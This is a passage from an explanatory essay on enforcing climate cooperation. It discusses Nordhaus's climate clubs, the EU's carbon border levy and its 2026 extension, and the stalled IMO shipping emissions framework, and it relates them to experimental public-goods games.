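Nordhaus modelled 15 regions that each chose whether to join a climate club. Without tariffs on non-members, no coalition with strong climate policy was stable. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent was enough to make nearly all regions join. At $100 a tonne, few joined even with a 10 percent tariff. The cost of cutting emissions rises faster than the carbon price, but the cost of the tariff to a non-member stays the same, so a given tariff can sustain only a limited carbon price. Similarly, in the Wenzhou game, a fixed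 fine of 3 units was more than enough when a contribution cost 1 unit, but would not have been enough if a contribution had cost 4.

In his climate club model, Nordhaus assumed that countries outside the club wouldn't retaliate with tariffs of their own. He also accepted that a club would need changes to international trade law, and no group of countries has set one up.

The closest existing policy is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Importers pay for the emissions released in making certain goods abroad, so that foreign producers face the same carbon cost as European ones. The first price, for the first quarter of 2026, was €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and importers must start buying certificates in February 2027, according to S&P Global's *Brussels confirms first CBAM certificate price for Q1 2026 at Eur75.36/mtCO2e* (2026). Making a tonne of steel in a coal-fired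 blast furnace releases roughly 2 tonnes of emissions, so the full charge would be about €150. The EU is phasing in the charge over several years as it withdraws free permits from its own producers.

The EU's carbon border levy so far covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 products high in steel or aluminium from 2028. This would raise the annual value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion (EUbusiness, *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026). Parliament and the governments still have to adopt the deal formally.

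The levy solves the problem of funding enforcement better than any of the laboratory institutions, because the enforcer collects money instead of spending it. But it is a weaker incentive than Nordhaus's tariff, because it penalises a country's exports of a few goods to one market rather than its decision to stay out of an agreement. A steelmaker with one clean plant and several dirty ones can sell the clean steel to Europe and the rest elsewhere, and its government need not change anything. A government does gain something by introducing its own carbon price, because the EU deducts what exporters have already paid at home, and that money stays in the country.

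The levy is also uncertain. The December deal includes a conditional "emergency brake" for price spikes (Silva 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*) and keeps a version of a safeguard mechanism that members of the European Parliament had wanted to remove (Silva 2026, *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*). A foreign government that expects Europe to suspend the charge when it becomes painful has less reason to act. The brake may also be why enough governments accepted the extension, which would be another example of Barrett's trade-off, within the EU.

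Countries outside the EU had no vote on its carbon border charge. Medinilla (2026), in *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, reports that India, South Africa and others have repeatedly objected to it as a unilateral measure that makes it harder for poorer countries to industrialise. The dispute came up again at the UN climate conference in Belém in November 2025. Medinilla also thinks low-carbon goods from countries with cheap renewable power could have an advantage in Europe. In the experiments, everyone faced the same published rule, and we know much less about how people respond to a fine they regard as illegitimate.

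### The shipping framework

Shipping produces about 3 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions, and a single UN body, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), regulates it. In April 2025 its members approved a Net-Zero Framework that would have set limits on the emissions intensity of ships' fuel from 2028. Owners of ships over the limit would have had to buy "remedial units", with the money going into a fund to help developing countries.

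On paper, the framework is close to a fine for free riders with almost universal coverage. It would have become part of an existing treaty under which ports inspect foreign ships even if the ship's home country has not joined, so a country could not have protected its fleet by staying out. The rules also would not have needed unanimous support. Amendments pass if two thirds of the members voting approve them, and they then take effect unless a third of the members, or members with half the world's merchant tonnage, object.

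Opponents therefore had a strong reason to stop the framework before it started. When members met to adopt it in October 2025, the United States threatened visa restrictions, port fees and other penalties against countries that supported it, and members voted to postpone the decision for a year. Countries can use trade measures to punish participation as easily as free riding, and this threat came from a country with a very large market.

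The delay has grown longer. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's environment committee ended its meeting on 4 December 2026 without voting on the framework. The United States, Saudi Arabia and several other countries oppose mandatory carbon pricing, and the United States proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate its implementation. The World Resources Institute (2026), in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, reports that most countries backed the core of the framework. The IMO's voting rules do not give a minority a veto, but its preference for consensus had nearly the same effect.

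Members did approve an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would enter into force in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 1 January 2030. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the framework's two levels of emissions limits with a single one that would split later, at an unspecified date, and leaves the limits themselves open. It would also let companies that miss the limits invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into the fund. They might earn a return on the investment, in which case they would not be penalised. A delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knows how the option is supposed to work.

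Barrett's argument predicts that negotiators will weaken the penalty to keep reluctant countries at the table, but this may not work. Tonga warned that the outline only postpones the main disputes, and Tuvalu's foreign minister said island nations were willing to take their case elsewhere, such as to the International Court of Justice.

Shipowners want a global rule. Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents them, said an IMO measure must replace unilateral carbon pricing so that ships do not pay several times for the same emissions. The EU already charges ships for emissions on voyages to its ports. If more countries did the same, the industry would have a stronger reason to press for a single agreement. But the governments that blocked the framework are mostly defending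 oil exports, which such charges would not protect.
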